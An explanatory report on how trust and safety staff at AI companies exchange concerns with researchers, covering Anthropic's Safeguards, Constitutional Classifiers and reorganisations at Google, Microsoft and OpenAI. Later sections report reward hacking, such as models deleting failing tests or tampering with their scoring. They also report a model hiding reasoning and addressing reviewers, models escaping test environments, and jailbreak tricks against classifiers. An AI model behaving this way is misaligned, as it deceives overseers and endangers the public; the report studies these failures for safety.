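# Trust and safety teams at AI companies: how they work with researchers and how concerns pass between teams

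## What trust and safety teams do at an AI company, and whom they depend on

Trust and safety teams set rules for how a product may be used, and they detect, investigate and act on violations. Online marketplaces and social networks have employed staff for this work since around 2000, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft now do too. At an AI company, these staff deal with people who use a chatbot to run scams, try to produce sexual images of children or describe plans to kill someone. They can close an account and, within limits, start a report to the police, but they cannot retrain the model or stop a launch. Many of the problems they find require one or the other, so they depend on colleagues who have different information and targets.

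### From marketplaces to chatbots

*Introduction to Trust & Safety*, published by the field's professional association, TSPA, dates the term to between 1999 and 2010 and lists eBay among the first companies to use it. "Trust" meant users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users from harm. Guarna (2026) writes in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another, while Meg Whitman, who later ran the company, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". Guarna argues that eBay's new trust and safety department reconciled the two approaches by letting the company present its control over users as protection of them. Other platforms then adopted the practice.

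Social media expanded trust and safety work. By the mid-2010s, the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing it, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026). Citron advised many of these companies, and Waldman studied them from outside. They argue that the work has since drifted from making products safer towards compliance and paperwork. If they are right, this matters to anyone who raises a concern, because a company can often meet a compliance duty by keeping good records, even if it doesn't change the product.

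A social network decides whether others may see offending text that a user wrote, but a chatbot writes the text itself, usually in a conversation with no third person to report it. If the company bans a user who obtained a dangerous answer, the model will still give that answer to the next person who asks in the same way. A lasting fix often requires researchers to change the model.

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, has argued that moderation and model training share a difficulty because both depend on classifying content. In a Harvard talk reproduced by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, he said that people agree on values more easily than on how to classify actual content. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which people or another model mark some answers as better than others and the training pushes the model towards the better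 ones. That marking is also content classification, with the same errors. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad, and it refused to give facts about sharks.

### OpenAI's first team

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Steven Adler joined that December to run product safety, when the company had about 180 people, some 30 of them on the team that built products. Adler recounted in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that there was no content policy yet. The terms of service ruled out obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance, and the content filter was "really, really inaccurate". Adler improved the filter somewhat at first just by changing the thresholds at which it treated an output as a violation. Engineering time was scarce, so the choice of what to fix first mattered.

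The team had also prepared for the wrong abuses, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had capped the length of generated texts because it expected political disinformation, but a pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations. Meanwhile, staff were stopping hundreds of actors with other aims, including people who used GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy.

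Trust and safety work fed back into research early on. OpenAI used its classifiers, models that label text as a likely violation, to clean the training data for later models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers built a better classifier from live customer traffic, after masking personal information. They held regular calibration sessions on cases where outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then rewrote the labelling instructions. Three of the paper's authors, including Adler, had also written the *Lessons learned* piece with Jan Leike, who led alignment research, so a small group of people were evidently doing several of these jobs at once.

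Willner came from the older branch of the field. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's short biography, *Dave Willner*, Willner started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset passwords, went on to write the company's first systematic content policies, and worked at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021. Willner then joined OpenAI as a consultant and later led trust and safety there. In 2023 Willner appeared on a podcast of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who do this work, with Todor Markov, the researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The episode, *GPT4*, includes a discussion of why T&S sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness". Sahar Massachi, one of the hosts, wrote in Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* that the pair's work ranged from large questions about controlling models to moderating the image generator DALL-E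 on launch day. After the conversation, Massachi also thought that alignment researchers were doing integrity work under another name.

That is a friendly account by a colleague from the same field, so it is weak evidence of how well the two sides got on. A story from Willner's Harvard talk is better evidence. When GPT-4 became available inside OpenAI in August 2022, Willner and a couple of engineers tried using it to apply a written content policy. Within a week or two, its decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time. A policy writer who had early access to the newest model and engineers willing to help could test an idea almost at once.

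Willner stepped down in July 2023, citing the job's effect on family life. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily, as DailyAI reported in *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023).

### Who does what

By 2026 OpenAI was recruiting for trust and safety work in several departments, including User Operations, Intelligence & Investigations, Safety Systems and Security. Its job adverts help show how the work is divided, though they describe the jobs the company hopes to fill, which may differ from what staff actually do.

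Some policy writers set rules for users, and others set rules for the model, such as how it should answer a question about a pathogen. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a job of the second kind. It sits inside Safety Systems, where many of the safety researchers work, and the writer's risk categories feed into training data, evaluations and monitoring.

Enforcement and operations staff handle flagged conversations and user reports, while investigators take on fewer, harder cases. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator*, a role for a specialist in violent threats, covers urgent cases that automated tools missed and includes briefing senior leaders. A newer role, *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, involves investigating the models themselves, for example when one gets around an obstacle its developers intended to stop it. The line between this work and safety research is less clear.

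Safety researchers work on making models behave as intended and resist misuse, usually without handling user cases. One OpenAI job advert lists their duties as putting new methods into core model training and coordinating with trust and safety, legal and policy staff. They may see little of what users write. OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* to design ways of detecting harm without exposing sensitive user data. The model training team, which trains each model and adjusts it before and after release, is even less involved with individual conversations.

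Security staff protect the company's systems, but the threat intelligence group described in OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* also pursues people who misuse the models, so its cases can overlap with those of the abuse investigators. Product teams are responsible for features and launches. Lawyers advise on what the company must report, keep or disclose.

The table shows a typical arrangement, and any one company will differ from it in some way. Companies do not publish how they judge these staff, so the last column is based on job adverts that list aims or measures or, where the adverts list none, on the usual purpose of the job.

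| Group | What it can see | What it can change | What it is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writers | Borderline cases, trends, test results | The written rules, for users or for the model | Rules that others can apply consistently |
| Enforcement and operations staff | Flagged conversations, user reports | Individual accounts, their own procedures | Speed, quality, coverage |
| Investigators | Activity across accounts and over time | Accounts, detection signals | Stopping serious abuse, clear findings |
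| Safety researchers | Test results, limited or masked user data | Evaluations, classifiers, training methods | Measurably safer models |
| Model training team | Measurements of the whole model | The model's behaviour | Better models, on schedule |
| Product teams | Usage, growth, complaints | Features, defaults, launch plans | Adoption and launches |
| Security staff | System logs, intrusions, hostile actors | Access, networks, infrastructure | Preventing and containing breaches |
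| Legal staff | Cases that raise legal questions | Advice on reporting and disclosure | Compliance, lower liability |

The people who read the worst conversations can change an account. The people who can change the model mostly see averages.

### One concern in five steps

In one hypothetical case, a company releases a new version of its chatbot that sometimes gives users starvation diets when they ask it to play a strict sports coach. Several of these users are probably fifteen. They have broken no rule and banning them would help nobody, so somebody has to change the model.

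The first step is a signal that something may be wrong. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching (comparing files with known illegal ones) and user reports. In the invented case, the self-harm classifier was trained on texts about cutting, so it misses a cheerful coach with a meal plan. The company finds out only because a mother writes in, and it would have had no signal if she had blamed her daughter's school instead.

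Triage, the first sorting of a flag, comes next. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained reviewers judge whether a flagged conversation breaks the rules or points to violence, needs a fuller review, or poses little risk. Most flags are likely to be harmless because real cases are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts, or 400 in a million. If a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will raise 360 correct flags and 9,996 false ones in a million prompts, so about one flag in 29 is a real case. A higher threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of the real cases.

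Reviewers also disagree, even about the most serious material. Willner described an exercise at Facebook in which twelve experienced employees separately decided which images to report as child sexual abuse and agreed about 40% of the time.

The analyst who opens the mother's message, with hundreds more waiting, could reasonably note that the user broke no rule and close the case. She could also *escalate* it, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority or with the means to fix it. These may be different people. Her manager, for example, has more authority but can't retrain a model either.

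The third step is the handover to a team able to fix the problem, which requires putting the concern in a form that team can use. The analyst holds one family's conversation, which privacy rules stop her from passing around. A researcher needs a few hundred prompts that reproduce the failure and some estimate of how often it happens. Without these, the researcher sets the concern aside as an anecdote. The concern can also go to the wrong team. The team that writes rules for users, for example, would correctly reply that no user had violated one. Companies know about this gap. In OpenAI's job posting *User Safety and Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, the analyst acts as "incident manager" on complex cases, linking product, compliance, legal and operations staff. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* lists "clarify ownership" with partner teams among the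 job's tasks, which suggests that ownership is not always clear.

Someone then has to decide whether to filter the chatbot's answers, which could be done within days, retrain the model over some weeks, withdraw the new version, or live with the problem. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make such a choice, and everyone without it gives advice, however expert they are. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* role can involve both, since the specialist will "make or recommend" enforcement decisions within set boundaries. The senior operations analyst must be able to use persuasion to drive decisions across teams "without formal authority".

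Decisions can go wrong in several ways. Two managers may each believe that the other has the authority to decide, so the problem stays in the product while they wait. The person with that authority may also be someone whose success depends on the launch. Competition can influence the decision too. Adler recalled that when another developer allowed a use without a particular guardrail, OpenAI treated this as a meaningful reason to consider allowing it. A hurried fix can also restrict too much, as in the shark problem. For example, it could make a chatbot refuse to discuss food with any athlete.

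The last step is to tell the person who raised the concern what was done. This is easy to skip because the people who made the fix already consider the matter finished. But the analyst is the one who would notice if teenagers switched from the strict coach to a strict ballet teacher and the new filter missed it. If she hears nothing, she cannot check the fix against the cases she knows. She may also conclude that the extra hour she spent on the mother's message was wasted, and close the next such message without the extra work.

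### Channels, ties and desks

How the analyst reaches the researcher affects what happens to her concern. A *formal channel* is a written route for raising a concern, with a named recipient and usually a duty to respond. An *informal tie* is a working acquaintance through which people ask, warn or persuade each other outside any written procedure. If she knows someone on the training team, she can send a message that evening and learn within minutes which details would make the case convincing. But nobody has to act on that message, and there may be no record of it that anyone can find later. The tie is also lost when either of them changes jobs. A form with a deadline still works after someone leaves, but it may sit in a queue that nobody reads closely. People often ask an acquaintance where to send the form.

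*Co-location* means placing people who must work together in the same room, on the same floor or in the same building. It is different from having them report to the same manager, and either can exist without the other. People who sit near each other can explain things, remind each other of requests and overhear conversations, while a shared manager can settle a dispute between two teams and change what each has to deliver. Adler reported to Murati and learned from her, on a call, that the founders of Anthropic were leaving. The account doesn't mention the two sharing a room. Anthropic has put enforcement staff and researchers into one organisation, called Safeguards, which is a choice about reporting lines regardless of where people sit.

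OpenAI's job adverts suggest that the people who raise a concern and those who receive it can work far apart and at different hours. The model policy writer works in San Francisco, in the office three days a week. The abuse investigator may work remotely from anywhere in the United States, and the child safety specialist from Singapore, Dublin or London. The escalations team described in the advert for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* covers nights, weekends and holidays in rotating shifts. An analyst who opens an alarming conversation at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is unlikely to run into a training researcher, and will need a written route to someone who is on duty.

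## Anthropic: enforcement staff and researchers in one organisation

Anthropic's enforcement analysts and some of its safety researchers work in the same organisation, Safeguards. It writes and enforces the rules for using the company's chatbot, Claude, and builds technical defences against misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering among the Safeguards staff.

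Almost everything public about how Safeguards works comes from Anthropic, much of it in blog posts and job adverts meant to reassure customers or attract recruits. The company has also published accounts of its failures. These deserve more weight because it had less to gain from them, though it still chose what to include.

### How a finding reaches the model

Policy staff write the rules and ask outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety to test them with difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, they worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to learn when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner pointing users to an authoritative source.

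Enforcement happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly 8,000 a day, so software must make most of the first decisions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Most came from hash-matching, but 2,018 came from a trained classifier that identifies new material. Threat intelligence staff track the most serious actors, which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) calls Generative Threat Groups.

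Separate fine-tuning teams adjust Claude's behaviour, and Anthropic describes several ways for Safeguards to influence them. The two sides discuss how Claude should and shouldn't behave, which informs the traits the company trains into it. If tests or monitoring find harmful answers, they can change the reward model, which scores Claude's answers during training. They can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a user's first message. Editing the prompt is much quicker than retraining but doesn't change the underlying model. In the invented case of the strict sports coach, Safeguards could ask for a new line in the system prompt at once, and for a reward model that penalises starvation diets in the next round of training.

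Safeguards can also use these routes to make Claude refuse less. Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how a model should respond to people who talk about self-harm. It passed the advice to the training team so that Claude would discuss the subject with care instead of refusing.

Anthropic says Safeguards "can work with" the fine-tuning teams when it finds a problem, but doesn't specify who decides if those teams have other priorities. The engineer in its job advert *Software Engineer, Safeguards* passes abuse patterns to research teams so that they can harden models during training. The analyst in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* runs tests before a launch, reports any behaviour that has got worse and is responsible for "driving mitigations where needed". Neither advert mentions a right to hold up a launch. The analyst's job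 is also open to remote staff, and the company expects most employees in an office only a quarter of the time, so colleagues may rarely work together in person. Anthropic (2026) lists three internal reporting channels for concerns that these working relationships don't settle.

### The computer use launch

Anthropic's best example of the arrangement working is the launch of its computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. In tests before release, staff found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Because it can control a browser, it could send fake messages as well as write them in bulk, whereas an ordinary chatbot needs a person to send them.

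Before the launch, Anthropic built new ways to detect such use and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of it. It also added protections against prompt injection, in which text the model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions that did not come from the user. To monitor the tool, staff have a model summarise individual interactions and then look for patterns across the summaries. For example, a promotional message that looks harmless on its own looks suspicious when the same account has produced four hundred nearly identical ones.

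This concern was fairly easy to pass on because it came from a planned test, so nobody had to notice it among thousands of customer complaints. Safeguards could also build most of the fix itself, without asking anyone to retrain Claude or cancel a product. The company's account gives no figures for the spam it stopped and doesn't mention whether the extra work delayed the release. The example shows that a risk found by testers can lead to new defences before launch, but it shows little about what happens when the safer choice would hurt the business.

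### Why researchers moved closer to enforcement

In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, a machine learning researcher. The team would study resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), automated ways of finding them, and monitoring for both misuse and misbehaviour by models. Nine of its ten named members had worked on Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks released before the announcement.

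The new team hoped that working closely with the rest of Safeguards would improve its threat models, which describe who might attack a system, how and why. A researcher who knows attacks mainly from published papers may spend months defending against one that real users have never tried, while enforcement staff can see which attacks users do try. The team also wanted rapid feedback on whether its defences worked, and experience of putting them into a product.

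The head of Safeguards, newly arrived from Google DeepMind, gave a more specific reason in a hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. In some fields, such as cyberattacks, it is extremely hard to tell legitimate work from harmful work by the text alone, so the team needed to combine the prompt and answer with "account signals" and anything else that might help. Knowing which account signals matter is part of an enforcement team's job.

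Some readers of the post doubted that good researchers should take these jobs. One argued that misuse through Anthropic's own service was a smaller danger than models with bad aims of their own, and that most people able to do the work could do something better. Another thought the main reason to do it was that the methods might also help control such models. The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment research was very important, but replied that other companies learn from Anthropic's defences, and that Google DeepMind had done so. The exchange suggests that a company with this arrangement can find it difficult to persuade researchers that work close to enforcement is worth their time.

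### Constitutional Classifiers

The work that led to the team dealt with *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone with little training could use one to get help with each step of making, say, a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block these attacks without retraining the protected model.

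The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse then wrote large numbers of questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated these, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, then used the results to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training examples, so a policy change can become a technical defence fairly quickly.

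The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

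One report at first looked like a successful universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the software around it had kept sending text, up to 128 more tokens (word fragments). The people who connect the classifier to the product had to fix this, because better research on the classifier would not have.

The classifiers went into production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic switched them on as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It needed people to look for jailbreaks in use, through a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find flaws), further classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and partners who share threat intelligence. When these people find a jailbreak, researchers can generate imitations of it and train a new classifier. Both groups also have to accept false positives,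 which here means that the classifiers turn away some biology students. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which omits sensitive details, argues that the defences met the company's own standard.

Attackers found ways round this generation of classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code and had Claude reassemble it. Others told Claude to call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so the researchers added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final design, the first check is a *linear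 probe*, a small calculation on the signals already inside Claude as it writes, which needs almost no extra compute.

| Version | Classifier cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
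| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The cost saving is large and convincing. If the old classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, as in the first paper, the new ones would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the falling rate suggests. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious weaknesses. If the new system were no better and each find were independent, testers would have had about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty along the way. They found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, but experts working outside the bounty found some in the two-stage version. Cunningham and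 colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the first paper. However, their own measurement of the previous generation was only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

The list of contributors credits fourteen people with infrastructure and one with supporting the monitoring of real traffic, but has no entry for policy or enforcement. This is good evidence that researchers and engineers worked together closely, but it shows hardly anything about what the people who ban accounts contributed.

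*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with a clearer connection to reviewers. Claude judges each conversation right after answering, and reports the kind of harm, a one-sentence reason and a priority score for human review. With the model Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both overlook would not lower them. Since June 2026 the method has provided the quick feedback the research team had hoped for, by revealing large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helping staff improve their other classifiers.

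By October 2026 the company had also automated part of the search for jailbreaks. Its target was to match everything its bug bounty participants could collectively find, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that target as met.

### Sharma's resignation

Sharma wrote most of the January 2026 paper on the new classifiers and resigned from the company effective 9 February. He had joined in August 2023 and led the research team from its launch, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. One headline, *Anthropic's AI safety head just resigned*, overstated his position, since he led one research team and someone else ran Safeguards.

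Sharma explained the decision in a letter to colleagues, which he also posted on X. Hawley (2026) reported in *A 'World in Peril'* that he cited global crises as well as pressures within organisations. He wrote that the world was in peril, and that AI and bioweapons were only part of the reason. In the passage that bears on Anthropic, printed by The Decoder, he described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

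Press accounts were more specific than the passage. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) linked the pressures to "the safety team", and The Decoder took Sharma to be suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. The passage names no launch, manager or decision, so nobody can check it against a particular event. It also doesn't specify whether the pressure came from executives, competitors or colleagues in a hurry. It is still serious testimony, because few people knew the relationship between research and enforcement at Anthropic better than Sharma.

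### Traffic that no one was checking

The hiring post had described classifiers that run over every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus. That was true of customers' conversations at most. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), citing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reported that the biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

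A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations reached no reviewer. Analysts can't pass on concerns about traffic they never see, even if they know many researchers. Anthropic later had a model review everything the contractors and its own staff had written on these systems. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The company therefore found little sign of harm, but for eleven months it had no way to notice any.

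Outsiders can check little of this. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can order an external review of the report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The blogger was still grateful for the report, and would have expected mistakes at least as bad but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Staff of the evaluation group METR did review a different part of the report, on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that they worked only from the company's internal version and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

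### Training environments and the April freeze

Cooperation is harder with the teams that train the models. A *training environment* is a task that a model practises by trial and error, together with the tools it may use and the rule that scores its attempts. In a programming environment, for example, the model might get faulty code and earn a reward when the tests pass. If the easiest way to earn the reward is to delete the failing test, the model learns to delete tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

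The person who builds an environment, its owner, may disagree with the team that monitors it, and both can be acting in good faith. For example, a model asked to speed up a slow program might store the answers to the test questions in advance. An automated monitor flags this as cheating. The owner replies that programmers store results all the time, and that the environment is teaching the model something useful. To resolve this, someone has to check whether the stored answers would help with any question outside the test. The owner knows the task best, but has a reason to prefer the innocent explanation, since a flagged environment means repairs and a gap in the training run. The monitoring team has a reason to suspect cheating, because people will ask why it missed an environment that went wrong.

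Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes how this worked in practice. Automated monitors reviewed all environments before and during training, but a human had to rule on each flag. By the spring of 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't say whether these reviewers were the owners or other staff, or how many flags they got wrong.

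Staff had an earlier warning in February, when they saw the model Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the training environments. They also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

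In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while owners tested and repaired their environments. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return. The faults ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many environments would have taught a model to cheat.

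The freeze helped where good working relations had not, because it stopped all owners from delivering new environments, so they no longer had to choose between that and repairing old ones. It required someone with the authority to stop everyone's work at once. Anthropic concedes that its process is still imperfect and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects its monitoring staff to work more with environment owners so that fewer flags are wrong. These two remedies could conflict, because more contact lets owners explain which flags are mistaken but also gives them more chances to persuade staff to dismiss correct ones.

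To see what harm flawed environments could do, researchers trained a large model on 80 real ones that monitoring or review had shown to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. An ordinary training run contains far fewer bad environments, so this result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, it suggests that wrongly dismissing a flag can have consequences well beyond one badly designed task.

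From early April, Anthropic's security team also directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers moved or what they took back to their old teams.

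The effort did not cover the tests that outside partners run on Anthropic's models. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times, after a partner's misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed. For most test records, it had been reviewing only a sample after the fact, and it searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

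## Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: moving or dissolving safety teams

Anthropic set up a research team inside Safeguards so that researchers would work closely with enforcement staff. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have moved existing safety staff, often closer to the people who build models or products, and their leaders usually said the moves would strengthen safety work. Microsoft's remaining team lasted about five months after one such move.

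### Google's two moves in 2024

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. It belonged to the office of compliance and integrity, in the global affairs division, and did more than 500 reviews in a year, according to OODA Loop.

In January 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left that role, and Google split up the staff of about 30. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that 90% of them moved to trust and safety and 10% stayed. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

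A Google spokesperson said the change brought the team "to the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts", which were already part of product reviews, and would help the work grow. HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring* repeats this statement and adds that the company had not told staff how it would carry out future reviews against the AI principles. That matters more than which department employs the reviewers, because if product teams no longer have to submit their projects, a reviewer may hear about a problem only after launch. The trust and safety team was also in global affairs, so the split did not bring RESIN's staff into the part of Google that builds models.

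In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai expected clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users". The note also covered several other reorganisations, which together were meant to simplify decisions and help Google work faster.

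Public accounts do not show whether these teams are still where Pichai put them, or who now does the reviews that RESIN used to do.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes general rules for the company's AI work, and the ethics and society team helped designers apply them. A former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* recalled that people would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how the principles applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where there were none. It also created a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone.

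The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. According to a recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told the team in a meeting afterwards that the pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, so much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. Montgomery declined, "cause unfortunately the pressures remain the same", but said the team was not going away and that more of its work would happen inside individual product teams.

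On 6 March 2023, the remaining staff learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating their team. Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks. The company's reply and the employees' complaint can both be true, because Microsoft could employ more of these people overall and still lose the ones who had shown designers what to do.

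The team's last large task was to anticipate problems with products built on OpenAI's models. One was Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions and launched in a few countries in October 2022. Staff found that an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. In a memo, they proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist's name could buy that artist's work. Employees say Microsoft did neither. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, so the dispute is mainly about whether those changes were enough.

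### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams more often than the other two companies. The main changes were:

- May 2024: the Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work on long-term AI risks. OpenAI disbanded it, as The Verge recounted, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Leike, who had been running the team, said publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products".
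- October 2024: the AGI Readiness team, which studied how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on leaving that the company was disbanding it and distributing the staff among other teams. The company statement quoted by Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, praised Brundage's plans for independent research but did not explain the breakup.
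- February 2026: the mission alignment team, created in September 2024. OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company described this as routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, as Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported.
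- July 2026: all the safety teams. They now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by Zeff, a reporter at WIRED, that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.
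- Late July 2026: the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it to streamline the company before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the July merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. It is not obvious why the company needed a second merger if the first had worked as intended. Chen's memo suggests one possible reason, that the pace of releases had since become too fast for the old arrangement.

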